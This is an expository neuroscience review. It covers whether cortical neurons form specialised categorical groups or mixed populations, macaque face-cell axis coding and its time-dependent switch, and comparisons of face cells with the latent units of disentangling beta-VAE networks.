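These studies are hard to compare because each used its own animals, task and statistics. Posani and colleagues avoided this problem by applying one analysis to recordings from across the mouse cortex, made by a consortium of research groups called the International Brain Laboratory. The final version, published in Nature in July 2026, covers more than 14,000 neurons in 43 regions. In every recording, mice turned a wheel to move a visual stimulus to the centre of a screen and earned water for a correct turn. The stimulus appeared on one side in 80% of trials for a while, then mostly on the other, so the mice could learn which side to expect.

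In the 2024 preprint, the researchers modelled the activity of 13,733 neurons using eight variables: the stimulus's expected side, actual side and contrast, the mouse's choice, the outcome, wheel movement, whisking and licking. They dropped neurons that the model predicted poorly and tested only regions with at least 50 neurons left. Three regions were categorical: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and the part of the primary touch area that serves the forelimb. Even there, not every group coded for a single variable. In the visual cortex, one group combined the side of the stimulus with its contrast and the mouse's choice, while others followed whisking or the expected side.

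Clustering grew weaker from the sensory end of the cortex to the cognitive end, with a rank correlation of −0.63 between a region's position and its clustering score. The correlation was −0.62 when the researchers used average firing rates in 16 conditions instead of regression coefficients, so the result does not depend on the regression. Groups did appear when they pooled neurons from the whole cortex, and when they pooled several movement and touch regions that had no groups individually. Posani compares this with a map of voters, in which districts lean one way or another but the people on any street disagree. Pooling also adds neurons, which makes groups easier to detect and may explain part of the effect. It cannot explain all of it, since the pooled prefrontal neurons still formed no groups.

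Strong groups limit the dimensionality of a population. Copies of a cell add no dimensions, so k groups of identical cells can have at most k. Posani and colleagues extend this to loose groups. With M conditions, k randomly placed groups and a scatter σ within each group, the largest dimensionality is

M × k(1 + σ²)² / (1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²).

Dimensionality here is the effective number of directions in which activity varies, which is higher when the variation is spread more evenly over them. For 16 conditions and three groups, the limit is 2.4 if the neurons in each group are identical. It rises to about 6.6 if σ is 1, meaning that neurons differ as much within groups as the group centres differ from one another. In the recordings, regions with weaker groups also had higher dimensionality.

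Shattering dimensionality was also close to its maximum, at about 0.9 or higher, in nearly all regions, even the categorical ones. Posani and colleagues calculated it as the share of random two-way splits of the conditions that a linear readout classified with at least 65% accuracy. They included only the conditions that a region distinguished at all, which ranged from 5 in one touch region to 16 in a secondary motor region. A high score therefore means that a region can separate whatever it represents in many ways, but the region may not represent the whole task. The two measures can disagree about the same activity, and The Transmitter attributes much of the confusion about whether brain activity is high- or low-dimensional to such differences in definition.

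### From mice to primates

The mouse result shows that a mammalian cortex can work with few specialized groups inside its areas. The same method found groups in the primary visual cortex and none in the prefrontal cortex, so differences in method cannot explain that contrast. The result also weakens the common inference that an area has specialized groups because older experiments found specialized cells there. According to Liam Paninski, who co-led the study, reports of specialized cells typically come from single electrodes, which can miss quieter neighbours that respond to a wider range of stimuli. Much of the classic work on monkeys used such electrodes.

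The mouse results don't settle whether the monkey's prefrontal or orbitofrontal cortex is category-free. The mice turned a wheel rather than choosing between juices, so the absence of an orbitofrontal region from the three categorical ones is little evidence about the macaque dispute. The model also explained on average only 16% of the variation in a neuron's activity, and there could be groups in the unexplained variation. Stefano Fusi, the other co-leader, acknowledges that neurons might behave differently in emotional, real-world situations, where chemical signals that modulate neurons matter more.

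Whether neurons fall into specialized groups also depends on where researchers draw the boundaries of the population. Neurons cluster across the mouse cortex because its regions specialize. The macaque's face patches are clusters of specialized cells if researchers treat the inferotemporal cortex as a single area, and separate small areas if they do not. The Zuckerman Institute reports that the team is now working with Ueli Rutishauser's group at Caltech to see whether the findings hold in people.

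Neurons might also be grouped by the computation they perform rather than the variables they respond to. Rediff's *Unlocking Brain's Flexibility* (2026) describes clusters of prefrontal neurons that perform the same computation in different tasks, storing sensory input in one task and an action plan in another. Sorting neurons by their responses within a single task could miss such groups.

### Single-variable neurons that look mixed

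All of these tests assume that the measured selectivity is real, and correlated variables can make a pure neuron look mixed. Suppose that a neuron fires 30 spikes per second when a mouse runs and 10 when it is still, wherever the mouse is. The mouse spends 80% of its time in the centre of a box running, but only 20% of its time near the walls:

| | Centre | Near the walls |
|---|---|---|
| Running | 30 | 30 |
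| Still | 10 | 10 |
| Average over all the time spent there | 26 | 14 |

On average, the neuron appears to prefer the centre. Comparing its rates in the centre and near the walls separately for running and for stillness removes this false preference, but only if the experimenter records running accurately. If the tracking software mislabels 10% of moments in each state, the neuron's average rate during "running" is 29.5 in the centre and 23.8 near the walls, so the false preference returns. The comparison cannot remove a false preference caused by a behaviour that nobody measured.

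Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026), in *INTENSE*, estimated how much correlated behaviour inflates apparent mixed selectivity in the hippocampus of 16 freely exploring mice. They tested each neuron against 17 behavioural variables, many of which overlap. Freezing is a kind of rest, for example, and a mouse in a corner is always at a particular position. About a quarter of the neurons were selective for at least one variable, and 19% of those appeared selective for two or more. Correcting for overlap reduced the number of mixed neurons from 1,480 to 868, so correlated behaviour accounted for 41% of the apparent mixing. Most of that drop came from rules fixed in advance, such as counting a preference for rest or running instead of one for speed. For the 260 pairs of related variables that the rules did not cover, the researchers checked whether each preference survived when they took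 the other variable into account, and both did in 93% of cases.

They then ran the same procedure on simulated neurons that each followed a single variable, using the recorded behaviour of the real mice. It classified 4.5% of these as mixed, compared with 11.2% of the real selective neurons. Some of the mixing is therefore real, but errors could account for up to two fifths of the mixing that remained after the correction. The procedure can also make the opposite error. It counts a preference only if it passes a strict threshold, so it classifies a neuron with one strong preference and one weak one as pure. The finding that most selective hippocampal neurons follow one variable depends partly on that threshold.

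A better task design can separate the effects of correlated variables more reliably than a statistical correction can. In *Mouse prefrontal cortex represents learned rules for categorization*, mice first learned a task in which a stimulus's category also determined whether to respond and whether a reward would follow. Many prefrontal neurons seemed to prefer a category. The experimenters then had the mice answer by going left or right, which changed how category related to reward and movement. This let them separate the variables with a regression, and only 4.3% of neurons were selective for category alone.

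The wheel task has a milder form of the same problem. A mouse that performs well usually turns the wheel in the direction the stimulus requires, so stimulus side and choice are correlated, and the regression can split one effect between them. This may have inflated the number of mixed neurons, including the group of visual neurons that seemed to combine side, contrast and choice. The correlation does not explain the decline in clustering from sensory to cognitive regions, because the repeat analysis with 16 conditions left choice out and found the same decline.

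## How face cells in the inferotemporal cortex encode faces

The face cells of the macaque's inferotemporal cortex are the obvious place to look for neurons that each track one nameable thing. In most of that cortex, nobody can predict which images will drive a given neuron, but brain scans show where to place an electrode to reach the face patches. In *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe* (2009), Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone found that the middle patch consists almost entirely of face-selective cells. Faces are also easier to describe with numbers than objects in general, because they all have the same parts in roughly the same arrangement. Researchers can therefore line up one face with another, which they can't do with a truck and a centipede.

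In the anterior medial patch (AM), which seems to be the last stage of face processing in this cortex, a few cells responded to only a handful of individuals, whichever way the head was turned. They looked like detectors for particular people, similar to the "Jennifer Aniston" cells of the human hippocampus, which respond to both the picture and the written name of one person. If they were such detectors, an experimenter could tell whom a monkey was looking at by checking which cell was firing.

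### Describing a face with fifty numbers

Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, tested this idea. They marked 58 landmarks on each of 200 frontal photographs of faces. The landmark positions describe the shape of the face. They then warped every photograph so that its landmarks sat at the average positions, and used the term "appearance" for the differences that remained, such as complexion. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, reduced shape to 25 numbers and appearance to another 25. Each face is then a point in a 50-dimensional face space with the average face at the centre. The procedure can also be reversed to turn 50 numbers into a realistic picture of a face.

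The researchers drew 2,000 faces at random from this space and showed them to two macaques, presenting each face for 150 milliseconds at least three times. They recorded from 205 face cells, 99 in AM and 106 in the middle patches (ML and MF), which come earlier in the processing sequence.

### The axis code

In the notation of *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024), a face cell's firing rate is approximately

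r = c·f + c₀.

Here f is the list of the face's fifty features, c is the list of the cell's fifty weights, and c₀ is a constant. The dot product c·f multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. The weights define a direction in face space, called the cell's preferred axis, and the firing rate depends only on how far along that axis a face lies.

A cell that responds to only two features, measured in standard deviations from the average face, might have weights of 8 and 6 and a constant of 20. A face at (−0.5, 1) gives −4 + 6 + 20 = 22 spikes per second, and a face at (1, −1) gives 8 − 6 + 20 = 22. The faces differ in both features, but the difference between them is at right angles to the cell's preferred axis, so the cell does not distinguish them. With fifty features, a face can change in 49 independent directions without affecting the cell's firing rate.

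The rival account is an exemplar code, in which each cell has a preferred face and fires less the further a face is from it. Under both accounts, a cell's firing rate can climb along one direction in face space, so observing such a ramp does not distinguish them. Along directions at right angles to the ramp, an axis cell's response should be flat, while an exemplar cell's should rise and fall in a bell-shaped curve.

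Chang and Tsao estimated each cell's axis by averaging the faces, weighted by how many spikes each evoked. The cell's response barely changed when faces varied at right angles to this axis. In a more demanding test on 22 cells, they computed each cell's axis while still recording from it, then generated 144 new faces on a grid with one side along the axis and the other at right angles to it. The response varied only 8.5% as much across the axis as along it.

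The cells that seemed to detect particular individuals followed the same rule. Their firing rate rises steeply near one end of the axis, so few faces evoke a strong response, and those faces can look quite different because they can vary in every other direction. The steep rise also shows that the linear formula is an approximation. To predict firing rates, Chang and Tsao applied a fitted curve to each face's position along the axis. On 100 faces left out of the fitting, this model explained 57% of the variance on average, against 42% for the exemplar model. Trial-to-trial noise limited any model to about 71%.

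If firing rates are weighted sums of features, one can also estimate the features from the rates. The researchers fitted a linear regression to the responses to 1,999 faces, used it to predict the fifty features of the remaining face, and drew the result. The drawings closely resembled the faces the monkeys had seen. Using all 205 cells, the researchers could pick the right face out of 40 candidates about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. The choice of stimuli made this easier because every face came from the same fifty-dimensional space that the decoder was estimating, and none had a strong expression or belonged to a monkey.

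Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on the study, reject the press claim that it had "cracked the code" of face recognition. They note that researchers had long proposed that populations of cells represent individual faces, and they call the idea of one neuron per face a straw man. Their objection to the publicity is fair, but it does not undermine the evidence from the flat responses about which population code the cells use.

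### An axis can blend many features

An axis cell is simple to describe, but it need not track a variable that anyone could name. Most of the fifty features are blends. The first shape feature, for example, changes the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes together. The average cell was significantly tuned to 6.1 of the fifty features, and some to as many as 17. Most face cells have linear mixed selectivity for these features, though each is by definition purely selective for its own axis.

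The same cells can look nonlinear in other coordinates. When Chang and Tsao replaced their features with principal components of the raw images, the axis model explained only about 30% of the variance. Whether the cells look linear therefore depends on the chosen feature space as well as on the cells.

Other descriptions of face cells fit the evidence too. Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues (2022), in *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, swapped the eyes, mouth, head and body between photographs of different macaques. Neurons in AM and a neighbouring patch responded mainly to local features and hardly at all to combinations of them. Local features seem easier to name than a 50-dimensional axis, but the two descriptions are compatible, because a weighted sum of blended features can cancel everything except the eyes, just as a weighted difference of cells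 P and Q isolated colour. Owaki, Vidal-Naquet and colleagues (2018), in *Searching for visual features that explain response variance of face neurons*, compared recordings with 560,000 small fragments of natural images. Similarity to the best fragment explained 45% of the response variance on average, and these fragments were moderately complex mixtures of edges and colours rather than familiar face parts. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, addressed the separate question of whether the axes of single cells line up with nameable features. They compared recorded face cells with a network trained to separate such features.

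Linear mixing also seems to conflict with the argument that simple readouts need nonlinear mixing. Chang and Tsao reply that faces already vary along many dimensions, so linear axis cells may be enough. They trained a small network to identify each of 200 faces from 200 simulated cells. Exemplar cells did better when the faces varied along only a few dimensions, but above six dimensions the two types did about equally well. With ten cells instead of 200, axis cells did better above three dimensions, because each one carries information about every face.

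The simulation covers an easy kind of classification, separating one face from all the others, but a linear readout of strictly linear axis cells could not sort faces by whether two features match. The sparse cells may help with that, because their steep response curves act like a threshold on a weighted sum, which mixes features nonlinearly.

### Do face cells treat faces as objects?

Face cells may apply the axis code to anything the animal sees. In *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex*, Bao, She and colleagues (2020) used a late layer of AlexNet, an artificial network trained to classify images, to extract features from 51 objects, each seen from 24 viewpoints. The main dimensions of these features form an "object space". Different parts of the inferotemporal cortex correspond to different parts of this space, and the face patches occupy one quadrant. The researchers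 could reconstruct general objects reasonably well from the pooled responses of four networks of patches, including those for faces and bodies.

Humans seem to have similar axes. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* (2026) reports axis coding at 41% of visually responsive recording channels in the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the temporal lobe, and 44% in the right. Some axes were easy to name, including one that ran from natural to artificial objects and one that tracked whether something was alive.

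Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, argue that face cells use a general code. They recorded in and around the face patches while macaques looked at hundreds of objects. A cell's graded responses to non-face objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces, and colour and simple shape did not account for this. Ponce, Livingstone, Kreiman and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, note that face cells also respond to some extent to clocks, fruits and single eyes, which suggests that "face" may be the experimenter's label for a more visual property.

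If a cell uses a general code, projecting every image onto one axis, an experimenter should find the same axis whether the images are faces or other objects.

### A code that switches after 100 milliseconds

Yuelin Shi, Doris Tsao and colleagues tested the prediction in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*. They showed macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects, and described all the images with 60 features from AlexNet. For each face cell, they estimated one axis from its responses to faces and another from its responses to objects. The two axes were essentially uncorrelated, and neither could predict responses to the other kind of image. Nearly all the object axes pointed towards the part of the feature space where faces lie, while the face axes pointed in many directions.

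This fits part of what Vinken and colleagues found. A cell's responses to objects reveal how much it prefers faces to other things, but in the new data they did not reveal which faces it prefers.

The researchers then re-estimated the axes in 20-millisecond windows. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, a cell's face axis agreed with its object axis. At about 100 milliseconds the face axis changed abruptly, and in the two main dimensions of object space it often reversed, so that a cell that had fired most for the most typically face-like images now fired least for them. This happened in 62% of cells in ML and, slightly later, in 57% of cells in AM. The object axis did not change. Cells also became sensitive to finer differences between faces, and the number of dimensions needed to capture 90% of the variance in the population's responses to faces rose from 79 to 91.

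To test whether an axis fitted to objects might fail on faces simply because faces are unlike the fitted images, the researchers ran the same analysis on artificial units that have a single axis by design. The face and object axes of those units agreed. Strong firing alone does not explain the switch either. Headless animal bodies made the cells fire more than some faces did without triggering it, while some degraded pictures of faces triggered it despite weak responses.

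A linear decoder trained on the cells' early responses failed completely on their late ones, and vice versa. Faces were easier to identify from early responses when only a few cells were available, and from late responses when many were. Shi and colleagues conclude that the cells first detect a face and then identify whose it is.

In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), the psychologist Johannes Fahrenfort, who was not involved in the study, doubts that the data establish this interpretation. He suggests that the switch could equally reflect a change in perceptual organisation or conscious experience. The monkeys only had to keep looking at the screen, so the experiment does not show how they used either code. The cause of the switch is also uncertain. It came later in AM than in ML, so feedback from AM probably did not produce it in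 ML. Tsao says that early results favour local circuits but are not "clinching evidence".

The switch also changes how to interpret the 2017 results. Chang and Tsao averaged responses from 50 to 300 milliseconds after each face appeared, so their single axis per cell combines two codes, and most of the window falls after the switch. The axis is still a good summary of a cell's average response to faces, but it doesn't describe what the cell encodes at every moment.

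### Slopes and peaks

Another challenge comes from experiments in which neurons' responses guide the choice of images. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, recorded from three areas along the visual pathway: V1, where visual signals enter the cortex; V4, an intermediate area; and the posterior inferotemporal cortex. They showed synthetic images, measured the firing rate at a recording site, and used a search algorithm to propose new images that should raise that rate. They ran the search side by side with two image generators, one that produces mainly textures and one that produces recognisable objects. The images that a generator can make form a manifold, a curved surface within the space of all possible images.

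| Area | Successful searches with textures | Successful searches with objects |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, texture images evoked a stronger response than object images from 50 to 90 milliseconds, and object images evoked the stronger response from 110 milliseconds onward. This timing resembles that of the switch in face cells, but the comparison is between two sets of images and does not show that a cell's tuning reverses.

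The best texture and the best object for a site usually looked different overall but shared a local detail, such as a curved edge or an orange-red patch. Wang and Ponce take this as evidence that the neurons respond to local features rather than exhibiting superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units and one unit responds to unrelated things. The evidence is modest, since pairs from the same site averaged 0.414 on their measure of image similarity and pairs from different sites averaged 0.397.

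Their results on tuning shape are the most relevant to the axis code. In a follow-up experiment, they started from the image at the end of an object search and moved away from it in many directions. When the search had driven the neuron to a high firing rate, 52% of the tuned directions gave a bell-shaped curve and 12% gave a ramp. When it had not, 25% gave a bell-shaped curve and 36% gave a ramp. A ramp may therefore be one side of a bell-shaped curve whose peak lies outside the images tested.

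The same could be true of face cells, and it would be hard to notice if the preferred face were far away. Suppose a cell's firing rate depends on the distance to a preferred face 2 units away. Moving 1 unit towards that face shortens the distance by 1, and moving 1 unit sideways lengthens it by about 0.24. If the preferred face is 10 units away, the sideways step adds only 0.05, and the cell looks almost like an axis cell. Chang and Tsao simulated exemplar cells whose preferred faces lay up to twice as far from the average face as real faces do, and the recorded AM cells had flatter tuning than the simulated ones. A more distant peak remains possible. Ignoring it would make little difference when reading responses to ordinary faces, but could make predictions for extreme caricatures badly wrong.

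## Whether single face cells match the units of a disentangling network

A face cell's preferred axis may blend several features into a combination that people have no name for. Higgins and colleagues asked whether the axes of cells in patch AM nevertheless line up with features people do name, such as age or a smile. A list of features drawn up in advance might omit the ones the cells follow, so the researchers trained a network to find features in unlabeled photographs of faces and checked whether single cells matched its single units. They found a close match, and concluded in their announcement that the visual brain "can be understood at a single-neuron level".

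The network was a beta variational autoencoder (β-VAE). Its training objective favours a disentangled representation, in which each unit tracks one independent factor of variation in the data.

### How a β-VAE works

An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers (the values of its latent units), and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from those numbers. In the face study, the encoder had four layers that detect local patterns and one that combines them, followed by 50 latent units. The decoder had the same structure in reverse.

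For each image, the encoder of a variational autoencoder gives every latent unit a mean μ and a variance σ² instead of a single value. The network draws a random value from the bell curve with that mean and variance, and the decoder works from the fifty random values. Training maximises

L = E[log p(x|z)] − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Here x is the image and z the list of latent values. The first term measures reconstruction, as the average log probability that the decoder gives to the original image. The second term compares q(z|x), the bell curves that the encoder produced for this image, with a fixed prior p(z), in which every unit independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For a single unit it equals

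½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

This is zero if μ is 0 and σ² is 1 for every image, in which case the unit produces only noise. A unit that carries any information about the image incurs a penalty, and β sets its weight. With β at 1, the network is an ordinary variational autoencoder, and the objective is a lower bound on the log probability of the data. *Jointly efficient encoding and decoding in neural populations* notes that choosing β by hand gives up this guarantee to get latent units that are easier to interpret.

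Averaged over all images, the penalty is the sum of three quantities: the information that the units carry about the image, the statistical dependence between the units, and the departure of each unit's overall distribution from the standard bell curve. A larger β therefore penalises overlapping information between units more heavily. But independence alone does not favour one factor per unit. Rotating two independent bell-curve factors, as in the example of cells P and Q, gives two blends that are just as independent, and a theorem shows that no method can guarantee finding the true factors without labels or further assumptions.

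The random noise in each unit can favour separation. Suppose face width affects many pixels and eyebrow height only a few, so a good reconstruction needs a noise variance of 0.01 for width but can tolerate 0.25 for eyebrow height. If each feature has its own unit, the average penalty is −½ ln 0.01 − ½ ln 0.25, or about 3.0. If both units carry equal blends of the two features, both need low noise to recover width as precisely, and the penalty rises to about 4.6. A higher β gives this unneeded precision more weight in the loss. Separation loses this advantage if the two features need the same precision, so a β-VAE may separate some factors and leave others blended.

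Pastrana (2022), in *Disentangling Variational Autoencoders*, found that giving the divergence more weight helped align three latent dimensions with the thickness, tilt and width of the strokes in 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The extra weight also makes the network's pictures blurrier, because the network drops some detail to keep the divergence penalty low.

### Matching cells to units

The recordings came from an earlier study, in which two macaques saw each of 2,100 faces three to five times, for 150 milliseconds each time. The researchers counted the spikes of 159 AM cells from 50 to 350 milliseconds after each face appeared. They trained 400 β-VAEs on mirror images of the same faces, using 40 values of β between 0.5 and 20 and ten random starting points for each. Most comparisons with the cells used the 51 networks that had separated the factors best. To see what a unit encoded,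 they varied its value from −3 to 3, held the other units fixed and looked at how the decoded face changed. One cell's firing followed a unit that seemed to control gender, and another's followed a unit that controlled the smile.

The researchers measured the match with an alignment score. For each cell, they predicted the firing rate from all the latent units with Lasso regression, which sets small weights to zero. They then divided the size of each unit's weight by the cell's total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. With D units in the network, the cell's score is

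1 − H, where H = −Σ p log_D p.

H is the entropy of the shares. It is 0 if one unit has all the weight and 1 if every unit has an equal share, so a cell that depends on a single unit has H = 0 and scores 1. The population score is an average over cells, with each cell counting in proportion to its total regression weight.

A population could get a perfect score even if every cell followed the same unit, so Higgins and colleagues separately counted how many different units were the best match for at least one cell. The β-VAEs had more varied matches than every rival model. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) identifies a similar problem in the disentanglement metrics used in machine learning, which can match one unit to several factors.

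To find out how high a score to expect, the researchers replaced the network's units with real cells. They drew 50 random subsets of 10 to 50 cells and measured how well the whole population aligned with each. These subsets scored below 1 because many cells have similar tuning, and a cell outside the subset may resemble several inside it. The β-VAEs scored about as well as the subsets (p = 0.43 for the difference). So cells depend on single model units about as much as on single other cells. This is a weaker claim than that each cell follows one feature.

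The networks that separated factors better also matched the cells better. The researchers measured separation without using the recordings, by checking whether networks with the same β but different starting points had learned the same units, ignoring order and sign. Across the 400 networks, this measure had a correlation of 0.96 with alignment.

None of the other models aligned as well as the β-VAEs. These models included an ordinary autoencoder, a variational autoencoder with β set to 1, principal and independent component analysis, and two networks trained to recognise individual faces. They also included the active appearance model that Chang and Tsao had used, which is a hand-built description of a face by its shape and appearance.

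The last test used 62 faces that the networks had not seen in training. An algorithm paired each latent unit with its best-matching cell, without using any cell twice. The researchers predicted each unit's value from that cell and gave the predictions to the decoder. The β-VAE produced recognisable versions of the new faces from 12 cells, while the variational autoencoder used 27 cells and the ordinary autoencoder 30.

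The difference in the number of cells is less impressive than it looks. Each unit gets one cell, so a network with fewer working units needs fewer cells. The researchers also chose the β-VAE for its disentanglement and its rivals for accurate reconstruction, and selecting for accuracy favours networks with many units. The announcement says the β-VAE's faces have better visual quality than those of the alternatives, but ratings by 300 people in the paper showed no significant difference overall between the β-VAE and the variational autoencoder. Both differed from the ordinary autoencoder. The decoder also adds a great deal that it has learned about what faces look like, so a plausible picture is weak evidence that the cells supplied the details.

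### What a high score can hide

The alignment score drops less than one might expect when a cell draws on several units. The table gives the score of a cell that draws equally on several units, in a network with 12 units and in one with 50.

| Units the cell draws on equally | Score with 12 units | Score with 50 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.36 |

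A cell that blends two features evenly is clearly mixed, yet it scores 0.82 in a network with 50 units. The table also shows that units carrying no information raise the score. If 12 of a network's 50 units are working, a cell that draws on all 12 equally scores 0.36, but it would score 0 if the idle units did not count. The definition counts all the units. The β-VAEs all started with 50, and a high β switches many of them off, so some of the 0.96 correlation may come from counting idle units. This can't explain all of it, because the correlation also held among networks with the same β, and randomly generated units that were equally sparse aligned much less well with the cells.

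The score also leaves out any tuning to features that the network has no unit for. Suppose a cell responds to smiles and to five other features, and the network has a unit for smiles but none for the other five. The regression puts all its weight on the smile unit, and the cell scores 1. A comparison by Higgins and colleagues indicates how often this might happen. They measured how much of the variance in each cell's firing was explained by its best single unit, and how much was explained by all 50 features of the active appearance model. The single unit explained at least half as much as the 50 features in only about 10% of cells, or roughly 16 of the 159. A single unit summarizes those cells well, but for the other 90%, most of the predictable tuning lies outside any one unit.

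Across the whole population, the β-VAE also carries less information than the hand-built active appearance model. *Explaining face representation in the primate brain using different computational models* (Chang, Egger and colleagues, 2021), the study that supplied the recordings, found that the active appearance model explained the cells' responses better than every other model except CORnet-Z, a network trained to classify objects. Higgins and colleagues accept that a handful of units cannot describe every face. They attribute the small number to their training set of 2,100 images, because a larger set gave at least twice as many disentangled units. Nobody knows whether AM cells would match the additional units one to one, or whether cells that now seem to match a single unit would turn out to mix old and new ones.

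The names of the units are also uncertain. The researchers showed 300 people how each of 11 units changed a face and asked them to choose one of 17 labels. On average, 32% chose the most popular label, compared with 12% by chance, and agreement ranged from 11% to 71% across units. Some of the disagreement was between similar labels, such as the size of the eyes and the distance between them. But people also split between gender and hair length, which one unit can track together if the women in the photographs mostly have longer hair.

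The images were grey, centred, frontal views in ordinary lighting, without beards or strong expressions, which made the task easier for the network. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that current methods need large sets of well-aligned images to separate factors cleanly. Faces outside the laboratory vary in angle, lighting and background, and this study can't show whether the match would hold for them. The spike counts also combined activity from before and after the switch that Shi and colleagues later found.

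### The "mixed" control

In the most important control, Higgins and colleagues tested whether the β-VAEs' units match single cells better than they match mixtures of cells. They built artificial cells by averaging all 159 real ones with random positive weights. The β-VAEs' alignment with these artificial cells was far lower than with the real ones, and almost as low as that of the random sparse units.

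This change is much more drastic than turning the colour and shape cells into P and Q, which left the geometry unchanged. The weights were the absolute values of random draws from a bell curve, and averaging 159 cells with such weights smooths out the differences between cells about as much as a plain average of 100. Because the weights are all positive, the artificial cells resemble one another. Even if the real cells were completely uncorrelated, any two artificial ones would have a correlation of about 0.64 (2 divided by π). Positive averaging squeezes the activity patterns towards a single direction, in which all the cells rise and fall together.

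The drop in alignment when cells are averaged shows that real AM cells are not thorough blends of the network's units. Each cell could still blend two or three units, because the average of a hundred lightly mixed cells is much more mixed than any one of them. Averaging also changed both the tuning of the individual cells and the geometry of the population, so either change could have caused the drop. A random rotation would have changed the tuning and kept the geometry, but Higgins and colleagues do not report one. Their results therefore leave open whether the cells' own axes fit the network better than other axes through the same set of points.

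Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, searched the same recordings for directions in activity space that would outperform single cells. They grouped the images by the pattern of activity each evoked across the 159 cells and took the centre of each group as a direction, which usually involved several cells. Across all 400 β-VAEs, these directions tended to score higher than single cells on the alignment measure and on a second measure of disentanglement. They were also easier to interpret in an automated test, in which a program was given the images that drove a direction most strongly and had to pick out another image that also drove it.

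Single cells therefore match the network better than random mixtures of cells do, but worse than well-chosen mixtures do. Both findings are consistent with cells being roughly, but not exactly, aligned with the network's features. Klindt and colleagues also found that better-disentangled networks aligned better with both the directions and the cells, so the 0.96 correlation is not specific to single cells.

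Comparing single cells with directions that pool several cells is biased toward the directions. Pooling averages out some of the cells' noise, which alone would improve the match to a model. The grouping also picks out images that affect the whole population in similar ways, and such images are likely to look alike. Klindt and colleagues found a similar advantage for group directions over single units in untrained image-recognition networks, so the advantage does not by itself show that a system has learned to store features across many cells.

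### Human brain imaging

Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, applied the same kind of network to published brain recordings from four people. The recordings came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each person had seen about 8,000 faces once and another 20 faces between 40 and 60 times. The network was a FactorVAE, a relative of the β-VAE that directly penalises statistical dependence between latent units. Soulos and Isik chose the best-disentangled of several hundred networks. It had 24 latent units, which they labelled by watching how each one changed a face. They agreed on labels for 14, adopted one rater's label for two more, and called the remaining eight entangled.

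The disentangling network predicted activity in two face-selective regions of the human cortex, the occipital and fusiform face areas, about as well as a standard variational autoencoder with the same number of units. The units for lighting and overall image tone predicted activity in the occipital area best. In the fusiform area, which lies further along the visual pathway, the predictive units included those for background, smile and skin tone, and one of the entangled units.

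No region matched a single unit. Soulos and Isik point out that voxels are too coarse to show whether single cells do, since each voxel contains a very large number of neurons and would look mixed even if every neuron were pure. The study does support using disentangled networks to describe face-selective regions. Soulos and Isik also note that only a handful of the macaque cells aligned strongly with single units.

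Using only the entangled units, which nobody could name, the researchers could tell from a person's fMRI activity which of two faces the person had seen, with above-chance accuracy. Some of what the brain represents about a face therefore matched these units. However, adding them to the eight units that describe a person's identity did not clearly improve accuracy.

### Tests with other cells and other images

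No study appears to have repeated the one-to-one comparison on a new set of face cells. Klindt and colleagues came closest to a replication, but they reused the original 159 cells.

The most direct test with ordinary objects compares neurons in two monkeys. If single cells capture the real factors behind images, the easily interpretable cells in one monkey should have close counterparts in the other. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) tested this using 3,200 natural images and recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques, with 58 neurons from one and 110 from the other. It compared each neuron's interpretability score with its highest correlation with any neuron in the other monkey. The two measures were positively but weakly correlated whichever monkey's neurons were being matched (0.16 and 0.14), and neither correlation was statistically significant (p = 0.10 and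 0.31). The same test gave a positive relationship in all twelve comparisons between four artificial vision networks. With so few neurons, the test could easily have missed a real but modest effect in the cortex.

An older result fits the idea of single-feature cells better. According to *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence*, Kayaert and colleagues found that many inferotemporal neurons' responses to simple shapes depended mainly on one property, such as curvature, tapering or aspect ratio. But the experimenters chose those properties in advance, and simple shapes vary in only a few ways.

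Dado, Papale and colleagues (2024), in *Brain2GAN*, compared two sets of latent features from StyleGAN, a network that generates realistic images. The more disentangled set better predicted activity in areas V1, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex of a macaque, for natural images as well as faces. But the prediction for each recording site combined all the features in a set, 512 in the disentangled one. The results show that the disentangled features describe the population's activity well, but every neuron could still mix many of them. *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex* (2025) also works at the level of the population, fitting groups of latent variables to the inferotemporal activity of two macaques.

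Only one test has used a closely related alignment score outside the inferotemporal cortex. Vafaii, Yates and Butts (2023), in *Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing*, trained networks on simulated visual motion, such as an observer would see while moving past a moving object. They compared the networks with 141 neurons from the macaque middle temporal area (MT), which processes motion. In some networks, the latent units formed a hierarchy, with some groups depending on earlier ones. Networks with and without a hierarchy predicted the neurons' responses about equally well, but the hierarchical ones aligned better for almost every value of β. Changing β had little effect by comparison.

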